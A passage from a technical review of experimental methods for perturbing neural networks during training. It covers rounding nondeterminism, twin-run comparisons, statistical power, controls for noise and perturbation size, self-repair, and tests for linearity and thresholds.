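Two branches with the same state and the same data can still diverge because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, where $(10^8+10^{-6})-10^8$ is computed as 0, but $10^8-10^8+10^{-6}$ is computed as $10^{-6}$. When a graphics processor calculates gradients for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, many units add their contributions in the order they finish, which varies from run to run.

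These tiny discrepancies can grow as large as the effects of a new seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness. The final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points when only the low-level routines varied and 0.23 when only the starting weights varied. In another test, they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, the accuracies of the altered and unaltered networks were 10 points apart, although both finished near 90%. Without deterministic arithmetic, drift between two branches is therefore not by itself evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

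PyTorch has a deterministic mode that fixes the order of additions where it can. In a widely used attention program, fixing the order slows the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%, though Qiang and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by scheduling the work better. Even in this mode, if the setting `warn_only` is on, PyTorch prints a warning and keeps using the nondeterministic routines for attention.

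A routine documented as deterministic may still give different results on a particular machine. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a rerun of a finished language model matched the first run exactly at only 30% of positions, and that deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was an attention routine that PyTorch's documentation lists as deterministic when a model is only producing output. Disabling that routine made reruns match exactly.

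The only reliable check is to compare actual runs. At step 199, Speck and Shepard computed a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. For each seed, all four conditions had the same hash, even across two machines. The matching hashes show that the runs were identical before the change, but not that training was deterministic afterwards. To test that, Truong ran the control branch twice from each of three checkpoints and required the weights, optimizer memory and raw outputs to match exactly. Equal accuracy would not have been enough, since two different networks can score the same.

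Exact agreement may not be achievable when training is spread over many processors. Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same stretch of training gave different results, so they trained three to five copies per condition and compared averages. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the effect. In one experiment, they replaced documents that a word-matching search had linked to science questions the smaller model had learned to answer. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, far more than the standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 points. On a set of general-knowledge questions, replacing documents found by a neural search lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 86.0%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.8 points. With three runs per condition, this smaller drop could easily be noise.

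### Fixing the horizon and the measures in advance

An experimenter who tries many horizons and measures will probably find an apparent effect by chance. Choosing them beforehand prevents this, but the choice has to suit the experiment. Truong used the test loss after 500 steps. By then, 61% of the networks had an accuracy below 1% and 14% were above 99%, so accuracy would have shown no difference for most pairs. Repeated continuations also agreed much less at 1,000 and 2,000 steps than at 500.

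Speck and Shepard chose their main measure, the loss barrier between each finished injected run and its twin, before training any of the 32 models. They also committed to one main comparison, between the true and the invented story. The average barrier was 0.0068 higher for the invented story, with a p-value of 0.51, so they detected no difference.

The meaning of such a result depends on what the experiment could have detected. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design would find with a stated probability, usually 80%, at a stated significance level, usually 5%. For paired runs it is approximately

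$$\text{MDE} \approx (t_{0.975}+t_{0.80})\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs, and the two $t$ values are percentiles of Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With eight seeds, this gives about $1.15\,s$. For the barrier, $s$ was 0.0276, and the exact calculation gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Halving that would take about 26 seeds.

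The average barrier between an injected run and its twin was 0.148, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of about a fifth of that. The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from −0.016 to +0.030, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

### How the horizon changed the result

To see whether the models had learned the stories, Speck and Shepard measured how well each model predicted them. For each story, they compared models that had trained on it with models of the same seed that had trained on the other story. Fifty steps after the change, the models that had trained on a story predicted it better, by 0.039 nats for the invented story and 0.044 nats for the true one. The advantage appeared in all eight seeds for both stories. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no advantage for either.

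| Story | Gain after 50 steps (nats) | Gain at the end (nats) | p-value at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| True | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

The evidence for forgetting is much stronger for the invented story than for the true one. The invented story's early gain is 1.6 times the minimum detectable effect at the end, so the researchers would probably have noticed if it had persisted. The true story's early gain is about half the minimum detectable effect. The reported figures imply that the 95% interval for its final gain is roughly −0.067 to +0.048 nats, which includes the early value of 0.044.

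The choice of comparison also mattered. When the researchers compared injected runs with their twins instead of with each other, the largest final difference, 0.052 nats, was for a story that the injected model had not trained on. They attribute this difference to drift common to all the injected runs. Those runs had also trained on 830 tokens of surrounding text that were not in their twins' training data.

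A short horizon can also mislead in the other direction. In the runs with the invented story, the training loss differed from the twin's by an average of 0.00007 nats at step 210 and 0.011 nats at step 280. A researcher who stopped at step 210 would have underestimated the later disturbance by a factor of about 160. The difference had fallen to 0.0014 nats by the last step.

### Distance and loss barrier give different answers

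While the gain on the invented story shrank, the weights kept moving away from the twin's. The distance was 1.4 after 50 steps, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. The content of the row made almost no difference, and even a row of random characters gave distances within 2% of these at every checkpoint.

Speck and Shepard judged the size of the change by comparing it with the gap between twins from different seeds.

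| Measure at the end of training | Injected run and its twin | Twins with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Replacing one row had nearly half the effect of changing the seed when measured by distance, but about a thirtieth when measured by loss barrier. Someone who used distance to estimate an example's effect on a model's behaviour would probably overestimate it. The loss on unseen text, another measure of behaviour, also did not differ detectably between the two stories.

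The two percentages differ by a factor of about 15, which Speck and Shepard call a lower bound because a network's internal units have no fixed order. Reordering the units, along with the weights that connect to them, moves the weights a long way without changing any prediction. Networks trained from different seeds end up with their units in different orders, which accounts for part of the distance of 532.9 between them. An injected run and its twin start from the same weights and largely keep the same order. Matching up the units before measuring would therefore have reduced the distance between seeds and raised the 44.1%.

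This argument covers only the distance. Lining up the units would probably lower the barrier between seeds too, which would raise the 3.0%. If it cut the distance between seeds by 10% and the barrier by half, for example, the percentages would become 49% and 6%, only about 8 times apart. The researchers caution that the two comparisons are not symmetric. Halfway between two seeds, the loss rises to about 8.1 nats, already close to the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing among GPT-2's tokens, whereas distance has no comparable ceiling. There is good evidence that the two measures disagree widely, but not that the percentages differ by at least a factor of 15.

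### How far these results reach

The study used one small model, one body of text, one injection step, one passage length and only one pair of stories. Running more seeds would give a more precise answer about Nicol and Harrington but would not show whether other pairs behave the same way. Speck and Shepard found that matching by seed removed almost none of the variation in their main comparison, and conclude that it would have been better to use the same computing time to test more pairs.

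The researchers registered the main comparison as a test of truth against falsehood. After seeing the result, they reinterpreted it as a test of whether the person in the story appears elsewhere in the training text. Nicol appears four times and Harrington never does, so the design cannot separate the two explanations. The measure and the statistical test stayed the same, and the result was null under both descriptions, so the reinterpretation did not create a false discovery. The researchers added the measurements of learning and forgetting only after seeing the main result, so those measurements are exploratory.

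The optimizer processes a replacement row like any other training text, so replacing a row is closer to an ordinary update than adding noise directly to the weights. But every replacement row contained a specially prepared passage, so the study does not directly measure the effect of swapping one ordinary training row for another.

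## Ruling out other explanations

A matched pair of runs can show that a perturbation caused a difference between them, but not why. A perturbation meant to weaken one ability may have worked because of its direction, because of its size, or because any perturbation at that point in training would have changed the run's course. An experimenter can test these explanations with additional runs because they predict different results.

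### Noise between runs

Even in a perfectly matched pair, a meaningless change can have an effect, as Summers and Dinneen found when they made a tiny change to one weight. One control is a *sham perturbation*, a change too small or too arbitrary to have the hypothesised effect. Another is to repeat the pair with new batch sequences, since an effect that changes sign between sequences is probably noise.

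Truong measured how well an effect repeats. The experiment used ten pairs of training runs, called seed blocks. The two runs in a block had the same starting weights and batches but different amounts of weight decay. From 114 checkpoints in these runs, Truong continued training three times with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and three times without. Each of the three repeats used its own batch sequence. The response was

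$$D = \log_{10} L_{\text{perturbed}} - \log_{10} L_{\text{control}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on unseen sums after 500 steps. A $D$ of 0.3 means that tripling the weight decay doubled the loss.

The three values of $D$ from one checkpoint differ only because the batches differ. Their variance, pooled over all checkpoints, was 0.00945. The variance between checkpoints was 0.1334. This second figure leaves out stable differences between runs and between weight-decay settings, as well as the noise that remains in an average of three values. Reproducibility is the checkpoints' share of the total:

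$$\rho = \frac{0.1334}{0.1334+0.00945} = 0.934.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.894 to 0.967. The standard deviation between checkpoints corresponds to a 2.3-fold difference in how much the perturbation multiplied the loss, while the standard deviation between repeats corresponds to a 1.25-fold difference.

Reproducibility fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The differences between checkpoints kept growing, but the differences between repeats grew much faster, from 7% of the checkpoint variance at 500 steps to 68% at 1,000 and 88% at 2,000. Later batches determine how training stretches or shrinks the initial difference, so the same perturbation leads to different results under different batch sequences. Averaging over repeats can still recover the checkpoints' own responses. Given the variances at 2,000 steps, the average of ten repeats would have a reproducibility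 of about 0.92.

A high $\rho$ does not show that a perturbation has an effect on average. If tripling the weight decay doubled the loss at every checkpoint, the effect would not differ between checkpoints and $\rho$ would be zero. The value of $\rho$ also depends on which checkpoints the experimenter includes, because a more varied set raises it even if the noise stays the same.

### Size instead of content

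A large enough change in any direction will damage a network. The usual control is a change of the same size with different content, such as one in a random direction. If the control has a similar effect, size is the likely explanation.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies massive activations, which are internal values far larger than those around them. From each checkpoint, the researchers trained an unchanged copy, a copy with the massive activation removed or doubled, and a copy with a change to a random channel that had weights of matching size. A comparison that controlled for direction indicated that the effect came from magnitude, although it had first seemed specific to the massive activation.

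Comparison with random changes of the same size can also support the intended explanation. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined 72 cases in which altering the input had made a language model fail. Moving the model's internal state halfway back towards its state on the unaltered input corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same length corrected 2.78%, and random changes perpendicular to the correction corrected 1.56%, so size cannot explain the result. However, each correction was calculated from that example's own unaltered version, so the experiment does not show that a single direction would correct all the failures.

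A control that matches only the total size of a change may not be enough. If an experimenter removes 1,000 chosen weights, 1,000 random ones may lie in different layers or be much smaller. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a stricter control, in which the researchers sorted the weights of each matrix into ten groups by absolute size, then drew as many random weights from each group as the targeted set had in that group. Speck and Shepard used gradient matching for a similar purpose with training text.

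A massive activation may have no suitable control, because it is by definition unusually large and the comparison requires other channels of similar magnitude. For random directions, a single control is too few because it may be unusually harmless or harmful. With 19 random directions, a designed direction that is no better than random has a one-in-20 chance of beating them all.

### Sudden and lasting interventions

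A perturbation can also have an effect by disrupting parts of the network that depend on the part it changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts the birds' singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit.

The main experiments, reported in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), tested Nif, a songbird brain area that sends signals to another area, HVC, which helps generate the song's timing. The researchers injected a silencing drug into Nif in five birds. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had become as unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with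 songs much like their old ones.

The sudden result alone would suggest that Nif stores or computes part of the song. To find out what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Background activity recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. HVC had apparently lost an input it normally received and needed time to adjust. The researchers call such an input *permissive*, meaning that the behaviour needs it in the short term but, unlike with an *instructive* input, gets no essential information from it.

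They also ruled out the possibility that the drug had leaked into HVC. The same dose injected 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song. The equivalent test for a network is to make the same kind of change in a neighbouring component.

Switching off a component in a finished network resembles the drug injection, because the weights have no chance to adjust. If training continues with the component missing, the other weights can adapt. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, continued training rebuilt the activation the researchers had removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers removed the neurons that represented a concept and retrained the model, and other neurons came to represent it.

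Recovery in a network is harder to interpret than recovery in the finches. The birds recovered without practising the song, so they had not simply relearned it. A network that continues to train on its usual data does get practice. Its recovery may mean either that the missing part was unnecessary or that another part learned to replace it. Continuing training on data that do not exercise the ability would help to distinguish these explanations.

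Behaviour can also recover without training undoing the original change. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to steer its behaviour and then fine-tuned it. Even when the old behaviour largely returned, fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports a similar result in songbirds. After researchers permanently silenced many inhibitory neurons in HVC, the birds' song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, but some HVC activity stayed abnormal.

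Lasting interventions sometimes have the larger effect. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting four internal features to zero while a model generated its output left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while holding the identified features at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to other pathways that compensated for the missing features.

Ordinary training often changes a component gradually, and a sudden perturbation can overstate or understate the effect of a gradual change. An experimenter can test for this by spreading the same total change over many steps and comparing the results. The experimenter can also measure abilities that the perturbation should not affect, because a broad decline suggests general disruption.

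### Self-repair

Compensation can begin before any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer in a language model, another layer changed its output and partly made up for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. They used the *logit* of the correct next token, which is the token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If a head directly adds 0.5 to this logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7 instead, later parts of the network have made the damage worse, which Rushing and Nanda call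 downstream breakage. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

Part of the repair comes from a routine rescaling step. Before calculating the logits, the network divides its internal vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. The change in the logit is

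$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct loss of 0.5 and an $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31. A 2% change in scale has repaired more than a third of the loss, without any component taking over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

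Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the remaining repair is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, and removing the earlier one releases that opposition. They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied that signal from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through zero to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

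$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a component with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=-1$ contributes −0.5 normally and +0.5 when the signal is missing. It appears to have started compensating for the missing signal, although neither $a$ nor $\gamma$ has changed. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at intermediate values well.

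The researchers attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because removing a head shortens the internal vector, while replacing a signal with its opposite may not. The evidence for standing opposition comes mainly from one task and from components the researchers selected for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so standing opposition may not explain self-repair in general.

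In a training experiment, either account means that a perturbation's total effect can be much smaller than its direct effect. Measuring the two separately prevents an experimenter from concluding that a change did nothing when in fact other components offset it.

### Checkpoints chosen because they respond

An experimenter who tries a perturbation at many checkpoints and reports the most sensitive ones will overestimate its effect. Some of those checkpoints really are sensitive, but others responded strongly because of the batches they happened to get. If responses follow a normal distribution, $\rho$ is the fraction of a checkpoint's excess over the average response that should remain, on average, in a second continuation. In Truong's experiment, a checkpoint chosen for an extreme response in one continuation would keep about 93% of that excess at 500 steps, but only 53% at 2,000.

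Trying many checkpoints also produces false discoveries. If a perturbation has no effect and an experimenter tests it separately at 20 checkpoints with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 64%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, here 20, which brings the chance back to about 5%.

Stopping an experiment as soon as the results look convincing causes a similar problem. Asiaee uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results. For 1,000 measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest version widens the interval from ±0.043 to ±0.095.

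To get representative checkpoints, the experimenter needs to select them without using the measured response. Repeating the measurement on sensitive checkpoints does not make them representative. Truong took the points from before each run's test accuracy first reached 95% and sorted them into a three-by-three grid by weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and training loss. From each run, Truong then selected the point closest to the centre of each cell the run passed through, and kept the six cells in which both weight-decay settings had enough seed blocks.

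The word "first" matters in this rule because some runs fell below 95% accuracy again long after they had learned the task. A rule based on current accuracy would have classified 47 of these late points as early.

### Descriptors that only track loss or weight norm

Researchers often want to use a *descriptor*, a number calculated from the network at a checkpoint, to predict which checkpoints will respond strongly to a designed change. A descriptor can correlate with the response only because both follow something simpler, such as the loss, the weight norm or, as in the pre-training experiments of Liu, Xie and colleagues, the learning rate.

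Truong calculated 15 descriptors of the weights, the internal representations and the optimizer's behaviour. Weight norm, training loss and test loss together predicted about 90% of the variation in a typical descriptor. Within a training run, the remaining variation partly predicted which checkpoints would respond more than that run's average, with a correlation between 0.33 and 0.46 on seed blocks left out of the fitting.

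In a harder test, Truong used the descriptors to match checkpoints from different runs. Each checkpoint's partner came from another seed block with the other weight-decay setting. Truong first chose partners using only the norm, the losses and how fast these were changing, then chose again with the descriptors added. Adding the descriptors reduced the difference between partners' actual responses by 16.1%.

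This looks like evidence that the descriptors identify checkpoints in similar states. But adding 15 quantities that closely follow the norm and losses also gives the matching procedure more ways to use the norm and losses themselves. To measure that advantage, Truong built a *conditional placebo*:

1. Split each descriptor into the part that the norm and losses predict and a remainder.
2. Keep the predicted part in place.
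3. Exchange the remainders between seed blocks, moving all 15 together, so that a checkpoint receives remainders from another block.
4. Repeat the entire matching procedure with these altered descriptors and record the improvement.
5. Do this 100 times with different exchanges.

Compared with matching on the norm and losses alone, adding the real descriptors reduced the difference between partners' responses by about 16%. Adding placebos, which contained no correct information from the remainders, reduced it by a median of 12.9%, and 30 of the 100 placebos did at least as well as the real descriptors. The 16% reduction is therefore not evidence that the descriptors add anything to matching across runs.

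Another comparison supports this explanation of the placebo's success. When Truong replaced the descriptors with artificial ones that kept only their relationship to the norm and losses, the median placebo improvement stayed at about 11%. With pure noise as descriptors, it fell to 3%.

### What the positive control can detect

The placebo test might have failed because it was too insensitive. To check, Truong used a *positive control*, a known signal that a working test should detect. The signal was the part of each checkpoint's response that the norm and losses could not predict. Truong added it to the remainder of every descriptor and reran the matching and placebo tests at several signal strengths. About 20% of placebos still did as well when the added signal was half as large as the descriptor's own remainder, but only 1.6% did when it was equally large.

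Truong then put the added signal and the descriptors' own signal on a common scale. The test reliably detected the added signal once it reached 0.710, but the descriptors' own signal measured 0.092, nearly eight times weaker. The positive control therefore shows that the test could have found a strong signal, but the descriptors may carry a weak signal that helps match checkpoints across runs, which this test would miss. Truong makes no claim about signals below the threshold or signals with a different mathematical form.

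The reproducibility of 0.934 is the only confirmatory result. Truong fixed the selection rule, the measure and the horizon before training the ten seed blocks behind it. Every analysis of the descriptors, including both controls, combined those ten blocks with five earlier ones that had helped shape the design. Leaving out one seed block at a time reduces overfitting to particular runs but cannot correct for choices made after seeing the data. Such choices are a greater concern for the positive result within runs than for the failure across runs. All the results come from one small model, one task and one kind of perturbation.

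### When a null result looks like robustness

If the perturbed run and its twin do not differ detectably, the network may be robust, or the experiment may have missed the effect, for example because it had low statistical power. To claim robustness, an experimenter should state in advance the largest effect that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Statistical power depends on the method of analysis as well as the number of runs. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits and found a difference of 0.033 in how often each agreed with the original. One method gave a margin of error of 0.067, so the true difference could have been zero. Another method, which accounts for how much the measurements vary, gave a margin of 0.016, small enough to exclude zero.

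A measurement taken late in training can miss an earlier effect, as may have happened with the stories in Speck and Shepard's models. In Truong's experiment, every original run reached 100% test accuracy by the end of training, so anyone who compared final accuracies would probably have concluded that tripling the weight decay had no effect.

A measure can also be too coarse, as accuracy was for Truong's networks at 500 steps. Loss can have the same problem if the calculation sets a lower limit on it. Truong used a limit of 0.00000001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, then checked that no measured loss had come near it; the smallest was 38 times larger.

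A perturbation may also be too mild to reveal a weakness. Asiaee tested the simplified networks by swapping internal values between two images and checking whether the original and simplified networks still agreed. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and a version made of randomly chosen units agreed 95.4% of the time. At a 50% chance, the figures fell to 68.9% and 52.1%. In a separate comparison at this strength, one measure of agreement gave 0.674 and another 0.578, whereas milder swaps had shown no detectable difference between them.

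Finally, two components may be able to replace each other. *Methods matter*, a guide to brain-interference techniques, reports that permanently removing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary deficit in eye movements, while damage to both causes a persistent one. Perturbing one component at a time would miss such a backup, so showing that neither matters requires changing both together.

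### Explanations, controls and warning signs

| Possible explanation | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | New batch sequences; sham perturbation | The effect changes sign, or a sham does as much |
| Size of the change | Equally large changes in many random directions | Random changes have a similar effect |
| Disruption of other parts | Gradual change; longer continuation; unrelated abilities | The effect fades, or unrelated abilities decline |
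| Selected checkpoints | Selection rule that ignores the response | The effect shrinks when repeated |
| Descriptor tracks loss or norm | Conditional placebo | Placebos predict or match equally well |
| Coarse measure | Continuous measure, such as loss | Most values lie at the top or bottom of the scale |
| Null from low power | Minimum detectable effect; positive control | The interval includes effects that matter |
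| Null from late measurement | Several horizons chosen in advance | An early difference disappears |
| Null from a mild perturbation | Stronger change; random alternative | Even a random alternative passes the test |
| Null from compensation | Separate direct and total effects; joint perturbation | The total effect is much smaller than the direct one |

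## Repeating the change at several sizes

Comparing a designed change with random changes of the same size can show that its content matters, but not whether its effect grows in proportion to its size. If a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.7, a change of 0.001 might raise it by 0.007, by 0.002 or not at all. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the change at several sizes and in both directions, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same batches.

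### Finding the linear range

The linear range could end at almost any size, so a first series should use sizes a factor of ten apart. Suppose that a perturbation of size $e$ has the effect

$$E(e) = 2e + 50e^2.$$

The first-order prediction is $2e$.

| Size $e$ | Prediction for $+e$ | Effect of $+e$ | Effect of $-e$ | Error for $+e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00205 | −0.00195 | 2% |
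| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 | −0.015 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 71% |

For a nudge of 0.001, the linear prediction is off by about 2% of the true effect. For a nudge of 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 and the true effect is 0.7. For a nudge of −0.1, the prediction is −0.2 and the true effect is +0.3, so the prediction has the wrong sign.

An experimenter who does not know the formula can halve each size and check whether the effect halves too. Here, halving a size of 0.001 divides the effect by 2.02, halving 0.01 divides it by 2.22, and halving 0.1 divides it by 3.11. A ratio near 2 suggests the response is proportional, and a ratio near 4 suggests the quadratic term dominates. A ratio near 1 means the size hardly matters, which happens when the effect saturates or when noise dominates the measured difference.

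The width of the linear range depends on how much error the experimenter will accept. In the example, the quadratic term is $25e$ times the linear one, so it stays below 10% of the linear prediction up to $e = 0.004$ and below 1% up to $e = 0.0004$. The width also depends on the training procedure. Some procedures respond to small changes much more smoothly than others, and researchers call this smoothness *metasmoothness*.

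Testing four sizes in both directions, plus the twin run, takes nine continuations. If each continuation lasts 200 steps and a full run lasts 5,000, the series uses 36% as many training steps as a full run. Running the series on three batch sequences takes slightly more steps than a full run.

The halving test checks whether an effect is proportional to the size of the change, but not whether the calculated derivative is correct. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) describes nudges to a trained image classifier along directions of high curvature, with no further training. The measured change in accuracy was about 0.57 times the first-order prediction, and the paper attributes the shortfall to curvature. Curvature can explain a shortfall at the largest nudges, but its effect should shrink relative to the first-order prediction as the nudges get smaller. If the ratio stayed near 0.57 at the smallest sizes,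 an error in the calculated derivative would be the more likely explanation.

### Reversing the sign

Reversing a perturbation reverses its linear term but leaves its quadratic term unchanged. Half the difference between the two effects therefore isolates the first, and half the sum isolates the second:

$$\frac{E(e)-E(-e)}{2} = 2e, \qquad \frac{E(e)+E(-e)}{2} = 50e^2.$$

At a size of 0.1, two opposite nudges have effects of +0.7 and +0.3. Half the difference between these effects is 0.2, the linear term, and half their sum is 0.5, the part that both nudges share. The shared part cancels in the subtraction, so the experimenter recovers the correct linear term even though the nudges are far outside the linear range. Ma and Nyarko's method depends on the same cancellation.

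The cancellation removes only even powers of $e$. If the effect also contained a term of $100e^3$, half the difference at $e = 0.1$ would be 0.3 instead of 0.2. Applying the halving test to the half-difference can catch this. Halving $e$ to 0.05 would reduce the half-difference from 0.3 to 0.1125, a ratio of 2.67, whereas a linear effect would give a ratio of 2.

Reversing the sign also reduces noise. The twin run's value cancels when we take half the difference between the plus and minus runs. If each run's measurement has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, half the difference has a standard deviation of $0.71s$, compared with $1.41s$ for one perturbed run minus its twin. The quadratic term requires the twin, and its standard deviation is $1.22s$.

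A purely even response, one that is the same for a change and its opposite, cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), a paper on models that predict the results of actions, gives the example of an object that falls over when pushed in either direction. Similarly, when a checkpoint is at the bottom of a valley in the loss, a small nudge either way raises the loss by about the same amount, and someone who looked only at the difference would conclude that the nudge did nothing.

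Distances and disagreement rates cannot show the sign of an effect, because they are never negative. In the linear range, opposite nudges give equal distances, so adding or subtracting those distances does not separate the two terms. The experimenter needs signed quantities, such as the change in the loss, the change in a particular token's score, or the full list of weight differences.

### The smallest usable size

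Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough change to a weight is lost to rounding. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. In bfloat16, a shorter format that makes training faster, they are 0.0078 apart. A change of one part in 100,000 can therefore be stored in single precision, but in bfloat16 nearly every weight would round back to its old value. Liu and colleagues advise measuring a change's size after converting it to the format in use.

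Many training programs store weights in single precision and convert them to bfloat16 to calculate the loss and gradients. Single precision preserves a tiny nudge in storage, but the conversion distorts it. For a weight of typical size, a nudge of one part in a million crosses a bfloat16 rounding boundary only about once in 5,000 cases. When it does, the converted weight jumps by roughly half a per cent. So instead of changing every weight slightly, the nudge changes a few thousand weights by comparatively large amounts. A nudge ten times larger makes about ten times as many weights jump, but each jump stays the same size, so the overall length of the change grows only about threefold. A response can therefore fail the halving test at very small sizes even if the underlying mathematics is smooth.

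The measurement also limits how small an effect can be detected. *Hessian Surgery* measured accuracy on 5,000 images, so overall accuracy could change only in steps of 0.02 percentage points, and accuracy on a single class changed in larger steps. The paper attributes the small positive intercept of its fitted line to this limit. A continuous measure avoids the problem, though noise between runs can still hide very small effects.

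### Saturation

At the upper end, a larger nudge can add nothing because the two runs already differ about as much as runs from unrelated seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training changed 5.14% of an image classifier's test predictions after 128 epochs. Training from different seeds changed 5.19%, so a larger nudge could hardly have done more. In short training runs, the same kind of nudge changed far fewer predictions than a new seed did.

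Small differences compound from step to step, so a perturbation's effect can be proportional to its size at one horizon and saturate at a later one. Shortening the horizon may restore proportionality. Shrinking the perturbation also works in principle, but over a long horizon the required size may fall below the rounding floor.

A saturated comparison can still show that two checkpoints differ or that a perturbation has some effect, but not how strong the effect is per unit of perturbation. If an experimenter divides a saturated effect by the size of the perturbation, a perturbation ten times smaller will give a "sensitivity" ten times larger.

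### Thresholds

Some responses stay at zero until the perturbation reaches a certain size. In the image classifier of Kwok and colleagues, once half of training had passed, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a loss barrier. Someone who tried 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would have found no barrier and might have concluded that the network was stable to perturbations of any size. Networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations, so the absence of a barrier did not mean that the perturbation had no effect.

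A model's choice of next token has a threshold too. If the leading token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $\mu$, the choice cannot change as long as every logit moves by less than $\mu/2$. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and a nudge of size $e$ narrows it by $100e$. Nudges of 0.001 and 0.003 leave the choice unchanged, while a nudge of 0.005 reverses it. An experimenter who records only the chosen token sees no effect from the first two nudges and a complete change from the third, although the margin shrinks in proportion to the nudge's size.

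Averaging over many tokens can hide these thresholds. If about as many tokens have margins between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, doubling a small nudge roughly doubles the number of changed choices. The average then looks proportional even though each choice changes abruptly. Thresholds are therefore most misleading in tests with few items.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report apparent thresholds in training itself. They fine-tuned small language models on ten hand-picked sentences whose correct last word had a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". They tracked a score that combines the two words' probabilities with the similarity of the vectors representing them. The correct word overtook its competitor after about four epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002, but did not overtake it within ten epochs at 0.00005.

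This is weak evidence for a critical learning rate. Ten epochs at the lower rate give the same summed learning rate as 2.5 epochs at the higher one, when the correct word was still behind in that run too. Training at the lower rate may only have needed more epochs.

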